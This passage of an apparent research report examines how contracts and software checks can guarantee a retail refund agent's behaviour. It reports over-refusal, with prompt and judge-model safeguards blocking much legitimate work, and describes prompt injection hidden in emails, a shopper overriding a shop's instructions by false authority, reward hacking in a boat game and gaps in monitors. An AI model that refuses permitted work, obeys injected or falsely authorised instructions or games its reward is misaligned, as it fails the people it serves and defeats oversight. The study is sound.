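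A contract that requires the supplier to report new abilities has to define "new ability" without naming specific ones. It could list the agent's intended functions and treat as new anything else the agent can do with the retailer's data or tools that a reasonable retailer would want to know about. This definition is an open standard, although the five-day deadline is a precise rule. The clause should also state when the supplier has "confirmed" an ability, for example when its staff have reproduced it once. If the contract requires reporting but not testing, suppliers have an incentive not to look for new abilities.

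Hart describes a precedent for renegotiation in the financing of start-ups. Kaplan and Strömberg found that investors often gain control of the board if the company's earnings fall below a set level, even if the founders have broken no promise. The retailer's contract could similarly trigger talks if wrong refunds exceed 3% for two months in a row, or if an outside tester accepted by both sides confirms a new ability involving personal data.

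The terms that apply if talks fail matter more than how the parties conduct the talks. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found that built-in procedures for revising a contract have limited effect because the parties can always discard it and write another. Each side will bargain according to what it gets without a deal. The retailer will accept almost any offer if it must keep paying for an agent it no longer trusts, but the supplier has a reason to offer something better if the retailer can leave without paying the remaining fees.

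Under the clause on losses, the party that can find a fault most cheaply has a reason to look for it. If a thorough search for unlisted abilities costs $20,000, the supplier can search once for a hundred shops at that price, while separate searches by every shop would cost $2 million in total. The retailer, however, is better placed to find faults that depend on its own products or instructions. Because "better placed" is open to interpretation, the parties might instead agree that the supplier pays if the fault also appears at other shops, and the retailer pays if it appears only with the retailer's data or instructions.

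Bridge and colleagues instead leave most losses with the customer, because the customer controls how it uses the outputs and can best judge whether they suit its purpose. That reasoning is weak when the danger comes from an ability the customer has never heard of.

### An agent that can infer illness

Suppose the retailer sells food, vitamins and pharmacy goods, and lets its agent read past orders to handle refunds. Six months after signing, staff at another shop discover that the agent can work out from a year of orders that a customer is probably diabetic or pregnant. The model hasn't changed. The agent still resolves 60% of messages, gets fewer than 2% of refund decisions wrong, and has not told anyone about another customer's health, so the supplier has kept every promise on the retailer's original list.

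The supplier has probably broken its duty to test if it never tested the agent with order histories connected, but it has kept that duty if it spent the full 320 hours over two quarters and missed the ability. The clause on known faults matters only if the supplier's records show that its staff had seen the ability before the sale, in which case the supplier was in breach from the day of signing.

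The duty to report has the most immediate effect. The other shop tells the supplier, whose engineers reproduce the inference two days later. The supplier then has five business days to warn the retailer. Without this clause, the retailer might learn of the problem from a newspaper.

The retailer uses its right to suspend and cuts off the agent's access to past orders for 15 days. The resolution rate falls from 60% to 40%, so employees must handle 10,000 extra messages, which costs $30,000 at $3 each. The agent does a third less work, so the retailer gets back a third of half a month's fee, or about $6,700.

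Meanwhile the supplier adds a filter that blocks statements about customers' health. The model can probably still infer health conditions, because removing that ability would require retraining and might not work. The repair clause should therefore require the agent to pass a test, not require the supplier to remove the ability. If the agent reveals no health condition in 1,000 varied attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about 0.3% of similar attempts, though someone trying harder might still get it to reveal one.

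An outside tester confirms that the ability involves personal data, which starts the 30 days of talks. The retailer asks the supplier to permanently limit the agent to the last 90 days of orders. If the supplier refuses, the retailer can leave without paying the remaining $240,000 of the annual fee.

The other shop had the same fault, so the supplier also covers the retailer's remaining loss of about $23,300. If the ability had depended on a customer list that only this retailer had connected, the retailer would have covered the loss itself.

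The retailer would be less well protected under the model agreement. It could withhold the order histories, but the supplier would have no clear duty to tell it about the ability. The outcome would depend largely on whether the agent had used the ability. The model agreement allows the supplier to process personal data only as necessary for the purpose of the contract. An agent that inferred a pregnancy while deciding a refund could therefore put the supplier in breach and make it liable for the consequences. The retailer could also argue that the inference was an unauthorised use of its data, which requires notice within 24 hours. If the agent could make the inference but never had, these terms wouldn't apply, because it wouldn't have processed any data in that way.

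Bridge and colleagues anticipate part of the problem. They warn that AI outputs can create new regulated data by inferring sensitive traits, and that suppliers may propose definitions of personal data that leave out inferences. But they make the customer responsible for ensuring its own use complies with the law, so the retailer might have to answer to a privacy regulator for something it didn't know its agent could do.

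### Whether these are only promises of effort

A sceptic could object that these clauses cover only the supplier's conduct, not the agent's, even though the retailer asked for a guarantee of results. A supplier might test diligently, report on time and repair the fault within 30 days, and the agent could still have harmed customers in the meantime.

The objection is right about the duty to test, which a supplier can keep without finding anything. But the supplier either meets the five-business-day deadline for reporting or misses it, however hard it tries. The refund and the payment for losses don't depend on its effort either. In the example, it owes the retailer about $30,000 even if its testing was the best in the industry. It has accepted a risk it doesn't control, like the person in Holmes's example who promises that it will rain.

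These payments make the promise enforceable even if nobody has named the behaviour, so the sceptic's first premise is too strong. The supplier's terms must be checkable, but they can refer to a loss, a deadline or a test result.

But money paid to the retailer does little for a customer whose family learns of a pregnancy from the agent. To prevent that harm, the retailer would have had to restrict the agent's access to old orders before anyone knew what the agent could infer from them.

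## Limits on actions that are enforced by software

The retailer can restrict the agent's access with ordinary software. A language model acts on the world only through other programs. To pay a refund, the agent has to send a request to the payment system, and a short program can check each request before the system processes it. If the program rejects every refund above $50, the agent can't pay a $60 refund, whatever phrase a customer discovers and whatever the model turns out to be capable of.

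Limits enforced by software are the strongest technical reply to the sceptic, because the guarantee depends on the code that enforces them, which engineers can read, and not on knowing the model. They work only for rules that a program can check, which leaves out much of what the retailer wants.

### Design by contract

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed design by contract in the 1980s, together with the programming language Eiffel. Meyer's idea was that two pieces of software should have written obligations to each other, as two businesses do. A programmer states a precondition, which must hold before a piece of code runs, a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes, and an invariant, which must hold before and after every operation. A refund function could have these:

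| Condition | For a refund of a given amount on an order | At fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The amount is above zero and no more than the price paid minus earlier refunds | Whoever requested the refund |
| Postcondition | The order's refund total has risen by exactly that amount | The function's programmer |
| Invariant | No order's refund total exceeds the price paid | The function's programmer |

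Suppose a customer paid $120 and has already been refunded $90. A request for another $40 fails the precondition because only $30 remains. A request for $30 passes, and should bring the total refunded to $120. If the function issues that refund twice and the total reaches $150, the fault is in the function, not the request.

When an AI agent requests the refund, the precondition protects the retailer from the agent's mistakes. The last column is also useful in a legal contract because it separates errors by the supplier's agent from errors in the retailer's payment system.

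### Contracts for agents whose answers vary

Meyer's conditions suit code that always gives the same output for the same input. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts them to agents whose output can vary. The precondition covers the evidence the agent must have and the authority of the person asking. The postcondition becomes a set of acceptable outcomes, since two differently worded replies can both be right. The invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces.

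The evidence condition addresses a common error. If the agent looks up a delivery and the database fails to respond, the agent may conclude that the parcel never arrived and refund the customer. Song's contracts distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed or returned old data. Without the required evidence, the agent must decline to decide or pass the case to a person.

Song also requires an agent to handle the same scenario correctly several times in a row. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time will succeed eight times in a row only 66% of the time. Song's template requires a perfect record on safety rules but allows some failures on quality.

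The paper offers little evidence that the method works. One of its two case studies is a set of runnable tests for an agent that allocates capacity. The other, about approving product reviews, is a constructed example with no measured data. Song acknowledges that neither is a controlled experiment.

Contracts for agents also differ in how firmly they hold. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels, which for a $50 refund limit would be:

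- **Prompt-only:** the agent's instructions tell it never to refund more than $50, and nothing checks whether it obeys.
- **Code-checked:** a program rejects or corrects any request above $50.
- **Capability-bound:** the agent has no refund tool and can only recommend a refund to an employee.

A supplier could describe any of these by saying that the agent "is configured not to exceed $50", so the retailer should ask which one it is buying.

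### How well checking works in practice

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) measures the difference between telling an agent the rules and enforcing them. The paper's program, ContrAgent, checks each request an agent makes to a tool against the agent's earlier requests. It can limit the amount of a refund and also require approval before the refund is made. If a request breaks a rule, ContrAgent blocks it and sends the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else.

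They tested it on simulated customer service in seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and an online shop, with 40 tasks in each. The written procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others. All four versions used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| The procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
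| A second model that judges each request | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

Prompt instructions and the second model both made the agent safer, but mostly by making it refuse legitimate work. With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The share of permitted tasks that agents completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, so the choice of model still affected how much work they got done.

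Enforcement software can only catch unsafe actions that its rules cover. When Xiao and colleagues ran the same rules over 5,435 recordings in which 23 models had done something unsafe, ContrAgent caught about 75%. They attribute nearly all the misses to gaps in the rules. A language model helped write the rules, and people reviewed them. Xiao and Liu also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so a test by outsiders would be valuable.

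ContrAgent can also grade an agent's past work. In one set of telephone-support tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini often acted before looking up the customer's data usage, even in runs that ended well. Because ContrAgent always gives the same result for the same recording, a retailer and supplier that used it to measure compliance would get the same count, though they could still disagree about the rules.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use a looser kind of contract with hard and soft limits. An agent satisfies the contract if two things are each true with probability at least *p*:

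- It breaks no hard limit during a session.
- Whenever its score on the soft limits falls more than *δ* below perfect, it recovers within *k* steps.

If *p* is 99%, an agent can break a hard limit in one session in a hundred and still satisfy the contract. At 100,000 sessions a month, that allows 1,000 breaches. The probabilistic contract sets a minimum compliance rate, which the retailer has to check with statistics.

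Their main experiment tested whether two agents fail independently, as an earlier version of the framework had assumed. In 18,000 trials, one agent handed work to another. When both were copies of the same Mistral model, they failed together in 90% of the trials in which either failed. If each had failed independently 10% of the time, the figure would have been about 5%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

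A supplier that has one copy of a model check another may get almost no extra protection, because both copies can have the same weaknesses. A program that compares a refund with a $50 limit doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

### Proof-carrying contracts

A refund limit is easy to write as a fixed rule, but many other goals are not. A car must not crash, for example, but nobody can easily list every situation in which braking or accelerating would cause a crash. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes stating only what must remain true and requiring the agent to prove that each action keeps it true.

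Their example is a travel agency's agent that books a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs inside an isolated program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a separate €300 payment for the agency. For every action:

1. The agent proposes an action and supplies a proof, written in the formal language Lean.
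2. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof must establish, using the contract and a model of everything the tool might do.
3. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message.

The statement to prove has this form:

for every state *s′* that the action could lead to, the contract's conditions hold in *s′*

Suppose the retailer limits refunds, including bank fees, to $10,000 a day. The agent has committed $9,940, and the bank charges up to $2 per payment. To refund another $50, the agent must prove that 9,940 + 50 + 2 ≤ 10,000, which is true. It can't prove the same for a second $50 refund, because the total could reach $10,044.

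An ordinary check would be enough for this sum. Proofs are useful because they can be very hard to find but still easy to check. The agent finds the proof and the trusted program only has to check it, so the trusted program stays small.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the conditions hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. They also prove that the agency gets its €300 only if the bookings and visa are in place, and that settlement or a refund begins by the deadline. Lean has checked the proofs. These results don't guarantee that the agent will finish the job, because an agent that never finds a valid proof does nothing and breaks no condition. The retailer would still need a separate promise that the agent resolves 60% of messages.

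The guarantee depends on several assumptions, none of which concerns the model's abilities or intentions:

| What the parties must trust | How it could fail for refunds |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The models of the tools cover everything the tools can do | The bank charges $5 when the model allows at most $2 |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone changes the amount after the check |
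| The records match the world | A payment that seemed to time out went through, and the ledger omits it |
| The conditions express what the parties want | The contract limits the total but not who receives the money |
| The agent has no other way to act | The agent also has the password to the payment system |

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. This record would be close to a list of warranties. The bank could promise not to charge more than its maximum fee, the supplier could promise that the Airlock works, and the retailer could take responsibility for its order records.

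The main text reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often agents would find the proofs in time or what the system would cost to run. People may also write the wrong conditions, as in Ciliberto and colleagues' example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proof-carrying contracts are a small version of a wider research programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

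A proof of this kind would answer the sceptic completely if all three components were right. The most serious objection is that the world model is a mathematical description, and no proof can establish that it matches reality. This is manageable for a payment ledger, but predicting how millions of customers would react to an agent's advice would require knowledge that nobody has. Ciliberto and colleagues note that even for ordinary software, studies of formally verified systems have found failures in the specifications and in the connections to unverified components.

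The specification is also difficult to write. "Do not harm customers" is harder to formalise than "no refund above $50", and a capable agent that pursues its task within the written conditions may cause harm that those conditions don't rule out.

AI systems can now write many proofs, which weakens the objection that proofs take too much work. Having more proofs doesn't make the world model or the specification any more accurate.

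Ciliberto and colleagues respond by narrowing the problem. Their world model covers only the tools and the quantities in the contract, and they verify individual actions instead of the agent. This makes the programme more practical in 2026, but the resulting guarantee covers payments, bookings and documents, not the AI system's effects in general.

### Why refunds are easier to control than answers

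Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, explains which rules software can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before it breaks one. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run of the program without knowing what would have happened in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

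Software can enforce a refund ceiling because the amount is in the request, the monitor can add up earlier refunds, and a payment above the limit is a violation as soon as the agent attempts it. The programmer must keep the running total in the order database. If the total restarted with each conversation, a customer could collect the maximum refund in every one.

An agent can keep every refund under the $50 ceiling and still get 5% of its decisions wrong. But if refunds are limited to $10,000 a day and staff check them every morning, a newly discovered phrase that triggers refunds can cost the retailer at most about $10,000 before somebody has a chance to notice. A supplier or insurer can price that risk without knowing the phrase. However, legitimate refunds above the limit have to wait for an employee, which may happen often after Christmas.

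A ban on disclosing other customers' data fails Schneider's first condition. Suppose a customer asks whether a neighbour's parcel has arrived, and the agent replies that there are no deliveries on that street today. This reveals information about the neighbour if the agent based its reply on the records, but not if it would have given the same reply whatever the records showed. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases because it has only the one reply to examine.

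Software can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider gives the example of a rule that stops a program from sending any messages after it has read a file. This prevents leaks from the file but also blocks harmless messages. The retailer could let the agent open only the records of the customer who has logged in. The agent then can't look up a neighbour's parcel, however the request is worded, but it also can't help a customer find out whether a gift reached a friend's account.

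Even this rule leaves gaps. Someone may log in with a stolen password, and the notes on one customer's order may mention another customer. The rule also wouldn't have stopped the agent from inferring a pregnancy, because the agent would have used the customer's own orders. If a couple share an account, the agent could reveal one partner's pregnancy to the other. A filter could block the word "pregnant" but miss a suggestion about prams. ContrAgent has the same weakness when it tracks untrusted data, since it looks for matching values and misses information that the model has reworded.

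A promise of truthful answers is even harder to enforce. A monitor can treat a reply as an action and check its recipient, length and exact words, but whether the reply is true depends on what the words mean and on facts outside the conversation. The same limitation affects security. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails and other text that agents read. ContrAgent cut the attacks' success rate from 18% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious request to a tool, and in some of these the agent did the damage in its written reply.

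The retailer can make some answers checkable by having the agent choose from fixed sentences instead of writing its own. For refunds, a program could fill in the amount and date from the payment records, so the sentence would be as accurate as the records. But customers ask about many things that no fixed sentence covers, such as whether a jacket will suit a wet climate.

For questions like that, proof-carrying contracts let the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its verdict. The Airlock can guarantee that the expert approved every answer, but not that the expert was right. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that someone could write a hotel description specifically to win a good rating. For free-form answers, the supplier can still promise a maximum error rate, which the retailer would have to check by sampling.

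## Whether a contract can also serve as an alignment specification

A program can check the size of a refund, but not whether an answer is honest or takes advantage of a confused customer. AI developers handle such matters by training a model to follow a written description of how it should behave. Such a description is called an alignment specification, whether people use it to train the model or to judge it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are two well-known examples. They describe much of the behavior the retailer would like its supplier to promise, so one document might serve as both contract and alignment specification.

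### How a specification differs from a contract

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use alignment specifications. During training, people or other AI models grade outputs against the specification, and the developer adjusts the model to score better. Some systems also use the specification while working out an answer.

The Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command" so that the model can tell which to follow when they conflict. It also tells the model to comply with applicable law. Anthropic's original constitution, from 2023, contained principles that could conflict and gave little guidance on resolving those conflicts, which Anthropic tried to correct in the 2026 version. Some of the original principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service, so a consumer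 contract has already supplied part of an alignment specification.

| | Contract between retailer and supplier | Alignment specification |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The two companies | The model, and the staff who train and test it |
| Purpose | To settle what each side owes and who bears a loss | To shape behaviour before the model acts |
| Interpreter | A court or arbitrator, after a dispute | The model, in every conversation, and the graders in training |
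| Remedy | Damages, credits, a refund or an end to the contract | More training, a new instruction or a filter |
| Whose interests count | Those of the companies that sign | Those the developer decides to include, such as users and the public |

An arbitrator has months to interpret one clause and hears both sides, whereas the retailer's agent has a few seconds to interpret a clause and does so 100,000 times a month. The contract also binds the supplier, not the agent, which may never see the text.

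A contract and an alignment specification can therefore be combined in two ways. A developer could train a model on a contract or on methods borrowed from contract law, or a contract could make the supplier pay when a model departs from an existing specification. Researchers have mostly written about borrowing from contract law, while the retailer's lawyers would care more about the payment.

### Why contracts and AI objectives have similar gaps

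The main argument for borrowing from contract law comes from a 2018 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, which compares contracts with reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each action a system might take in each situation, and training pushes the system towards actions with high numbers. A complete contract would do the same for a human worker by stating what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance.

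Neither can be complete in practice. If twenty yes-or-no facts can matter to a refund, they produce over a million combinations, and somebody would have to value each possible decision in all of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons why contracts have gaps with reasons why designers specify the wrong reward:

- Designers overlook situations, as contract drafters do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points without finishing the race.
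- Engineering a fuller reward costs money, as drafting does.
- A court can't enforce a term that it can't verify, and a designer can't use a goal that no known method can teach.
- Designers may plan to revise the reward later, as companies plan to renegotiate.

The analogy between contracts and rewards is weaker for strategic behaviour, because designers and machines don't bargain over the reward. In principle the AI has no interests of its own and pursues the designer's goal. But it pursues the goal as written, so a conflict still arises wherever the written reward differs from the intended one.

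Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill those gaps with expectations from outside the contract. In the paper's example, a worker is paid a fee for each box carried across a room, and the contract doesn't mention a vase that stands in the way. The worker walks around the vase anyway, expecting that breaking it would bring blame, a deduction from the fee or a bad reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

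Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the robot needs the worker's ability to predict what a community would condemn, and a reason to give that prediction weight, rather than a list of rules about vases. If the boxes hold equipment for dying patients, few people would mind a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. A refund agent would need that ability when a customer asks to return a gift bought for someone who has since died. The refund policy may require the recipient's signature, but any decent employee would know not to ask for it.

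The paper offers this as a conjecture and reports no experiment. Language models have since made it more plausible that an AI system could predict disapproval, because they learn from huge amounts of text in which people praise and criticise one another. But a guarantee needs the system to act on those predictions, which doesn't follow from being able to make them.

### Contractualist and legal alignment

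Contractualism is the view in moral philosophy that fair rules are those the people affected could agree to. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues apply a version of it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role, rather than the preferences of whoever is using it. Despite the name, their argument gives little support to using commercial contracts as specifications, because the retailer's customers and couriers have a stake in how the agent behaves but don't sign the supply contract. The paper is a philosophical argument, so it doesn't show that such a negotiation would succeed or that a model trained on the result would behave better.

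Kolt and colleagues, who include Gillian Hadfield, would draw on law that already exists. They describe three routes, which for the refund agent might work like this:

- **Content:** the agent follows the legal rules that would bind a human in its place, so it does not lie to a customer about the right to a refund.
- **Interpretation:** when an instruction is unclear, the agent uses methods that judges use, such as comparing earlier cases or asking what the rule is for.
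- **Structure:** developers copy legal relationships. Under agency law, for example, an employee must sometimes ask the employer before acting on a doubtful instruction.

The evidence so far is thin, and Kolt and colleagues call the evaluation of legal alignment a nascent field. Several existing benchmarks cover narrow subjects, such as the EU's data protection and AI laws. Most tests of legal skill measure whether a model can answer legal questions, not whether it obeys the law while doing other work. One study they cite explores whether judges' rules of interpretation can reduce ambiguity in the principles used to train a model.

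Developers would also have to make choices that the survey leaves open. If a German customer writes to an American shop whose agent runs on a server in Ireland, they would have to decide which country's law the agent follows and whether a high probability of compliance is enough. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum standard of good behaviour, to be used alongside other methods and laws that make companies liable.

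The strongest reason given for preferring law is that democratic institutions make it in public, whereas companies write their own specifications. That reason does not extend to private contracts. Two companies that negotiate refund terms in confidence give the public no more say than Anthropic or OpenAI does, and probably less, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish their specifications.

A proposal from November 2026 would attach legal documents to agents directly. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. It would work in three steps:

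1. A registry records each AI system and links it to an identifiable person or company.
2. Cryptography ties the system to "smart legal instruments", which are legal documents that a computer can evaluate.
3. When the agent acts, software evaluates the act against those instruments, which can also bring in the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment.

Ordinary access controls can stop an agent from reaching a payment system, but they don't establish who authorised it to pay or who is responsible for a mistake. AULA is mainly meant to establish this. If the retailer's agent agreed a bulk refund with a supplier's agent, each company could look up who was responsible for the other's agent.

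AULA comes closer than the other proposals to using a contract as a specification, because the same instrument would state the parties' rights and constrain the agent. It provides for fixed clauses and for "semantic evaluation". A $50 refund limit can be written as a fixed clause, but a duty to treat customers fairly would need an evaluator that can assess fairness, and someone would have to show that it does so well. Blycha and colleagues list a formal specification, an analysis of possible attacks and empirical validation among their open questions. Their prediction of broad economic instability without such infrastructure has not yet been tested.

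### Whether OpenAI already warrants the Model Spec

The documentation warranty in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement covers any documentation that the company "makes publicly available". OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, so if the Model Spec counts as documentation, every business customer already has a warranty that the models behave roughly as it describes.

Suppose the retailer buys directly from OpenAI and instructs its agent to refuse refunds after 90 days. A shopper falsely claims that the manager has lifted the rule, and the agent pays the refund. The chain of command ranks the retailer's instructions above the shopper's, so if this happens in 500 of 10,000 refund decisions, the retailer could argue that the service does not conform to its documentation.

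Several points would favour the retailer. The definition isn't limited to technical manuals, and the Model Spec is a public document in which the seller describes its product's intended behaviour. The entire-agreement clause doesn't exclude documentation, because the warranty refers to it. The sentence providing the services "as is" is expressly subject to the warranty. If the meaning is still unclear, courts often read a standard term against the company that wrote it.

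OpenAI could reasonably argue that the Model Spec is not documentation. Documentation usually explains how a product works and how to use it, while a specification sets out how a model *should* behave, and a seller can publish a target without promising to have reached it. OpenAI could also point out that the entire-agreement clause incorporates three policies by name, on particular services, on sharing and publication, and on permitted uses, and that the Model Spec is not one of them. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the clause doesn't name developer guides either, and they are clearly documentation.

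The accuracy clauses are a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI uses them to decline all responsibility for the model's outputs. Customers encounter a language model's behaviour almost entirely through its outputs, so a broad reading of these clauses would leave a warranty of behaviour with nothing to cover. The retailer could reply that letting a shopper overrule the shop means obeying the wrong person, which is a different fault from making an inaccurate statement, such as giving the wrong delivery date.

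OpenAI probably has the better argument about the document as a whole. An arbitrator would hesitate to find that a company had warranted to every business customer that its models uphold fairness. The retailer has a better chance with a concrete passage, such as the ranking of instructions, because a tester can count the failures.

A customer who won might recover little, because the cap of one year's fees and the exclusion of lost profits would still apply. Most disputes go to a single private arbitrator, and customers can't bring a class action, so a ruling for one retailer won't necessarily help the next, and the question could stay unsettled for years.

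OpenAI can also change the text. If it judges a change to the agreement or the named policies to be material to the customer, it must give at least 30 days' notice. Customers with a signed order form are largely protected from such changes. Neither rule mentions documentation, so if OpenAI rewrote the ranking of instructions in June, the agent's behaviour would probably have to match only the June version from then on.

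The warranty belongs only to the customer, because the agreement gives no rights to third parties (clause 16.10). A shopper deceived by the agent could not rely on the Model Spec's honesty rules, even though those rules exist largely for people in the shopper's position.

The retailer can avoid most of this argument when it signs, because the order form prevails over the rest of the agreement. It could attach a dated copy of the Model Spec to the form, list the passages it relies on and give each one a test. The test for the ranking of instructions might be that the agent gives in to no more than 10 of 1,000 staged attempts to override the retailer's instructions. Anthropic's standard terms have no documentation warranty, so a customer that wanted to enforce Claude's constitution would have to negotiate that warranty as well as the test.

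If all published specifications were treated as warranties, a developer would have to pay for every departure from its specification and would be tempted to make the document vaguer or stop publishing it. Customers would then lose the clearest public statement of what the developer was aiming for. Warranting only a short list of chosen passages creates much less of this pressure.

### Model behaviour in US government contracts

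The US government has gone further than most private buyers by writing rules about model behaviour into its contracts. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The first requires a model to be truthful when asked for facts or analysis and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be a neutral tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

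In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires every new purchase of a language model to include contract terms on the two principles. Agencies should make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it, and it is not binding for national security systems.

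OMB's memorandum sets no maximum rate of false or partisan answers. Sellers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs. If an agency thinks this minimum isn't enough, it may request extra information, including the results of bias tests. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* instead presents the memorandum as an order to measure and disclose bias. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum in March for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

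The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff from May, contains an actual clause. Its promises vary in strength:

| Subject | What the contractor promises | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | It used reasonably designed processes to promote factual outputs | Effort |
| Neutrality | Default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint | Result |
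| Known faults | It documents known limitations and failure modes | Disclosure |
| Changes | It gives advance written notice of material changes likely to affect truth, neutrality or safety | Notice |
| Repeated errors | It takes reasonable corrective measures at no extra cost | Repair |

If the contractor doesn't cure a breach in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend particular functions or seek to terminate the contract. The clause is a small alignment specification by the definition at the start of this section, since it states how a model should behave and the buyer uses it to judge the model. It doesn't specify an error rate. The Department of Energy tells its staff to put minimum accuracy thresholds in the description of the work, where they can vary by project.

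The promise about neutrality is the easier one to test. The clause mentions "prompt pairs", in which a tester asks the same question about, say, two political parties and compares the answers. Suppose graders see a difference in 200 pairs, and the answers favour the same party in 120 of them. A neutral model would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 0.6% of the time. But people have to choose the questions and grade the answers, and a partisan grader can make a neutral model fail.

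The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, went further in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft published in March. The draft would have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting terms from the seller. It would also have prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the seller's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training.

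That combination would have been difficult to carry out. A seller can delete a refusal rule from the agent's standing instructions or switch off a filter. But if the model refuses because its developer trained it on a specification, the refusal is in the weights, and the seller would have had to prevent it without changing them. It is much easier for a buyer to override a document that binds the seller than one the model has already been trained on.

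After objections from industry, GSA published a narrower draft in June and took comments until August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covers only the work in the contract. Contractors would also get written notice and a chance to correct a violation before they owe the cost of removing the system. But the duty to be unbiased became stricter. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft asked for "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, while the June draft requires contractors to ensure it.

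### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the March draft to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. The department had reportedly insisted on using Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

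When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and two courts came to different conclusions:

- On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports Lin's finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out.
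- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic said it was considering whether to ask the full court to review the decision.

The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A licence for all lawful purposes would not remove that danger, because it permits the buyer to use the model without specifying how the model will respond to a soldier's request. A buyer that fears refusals needs a performance guarantee, such as a promise that the model will carry out at least 99% of the authorised tasks in an agreed test.

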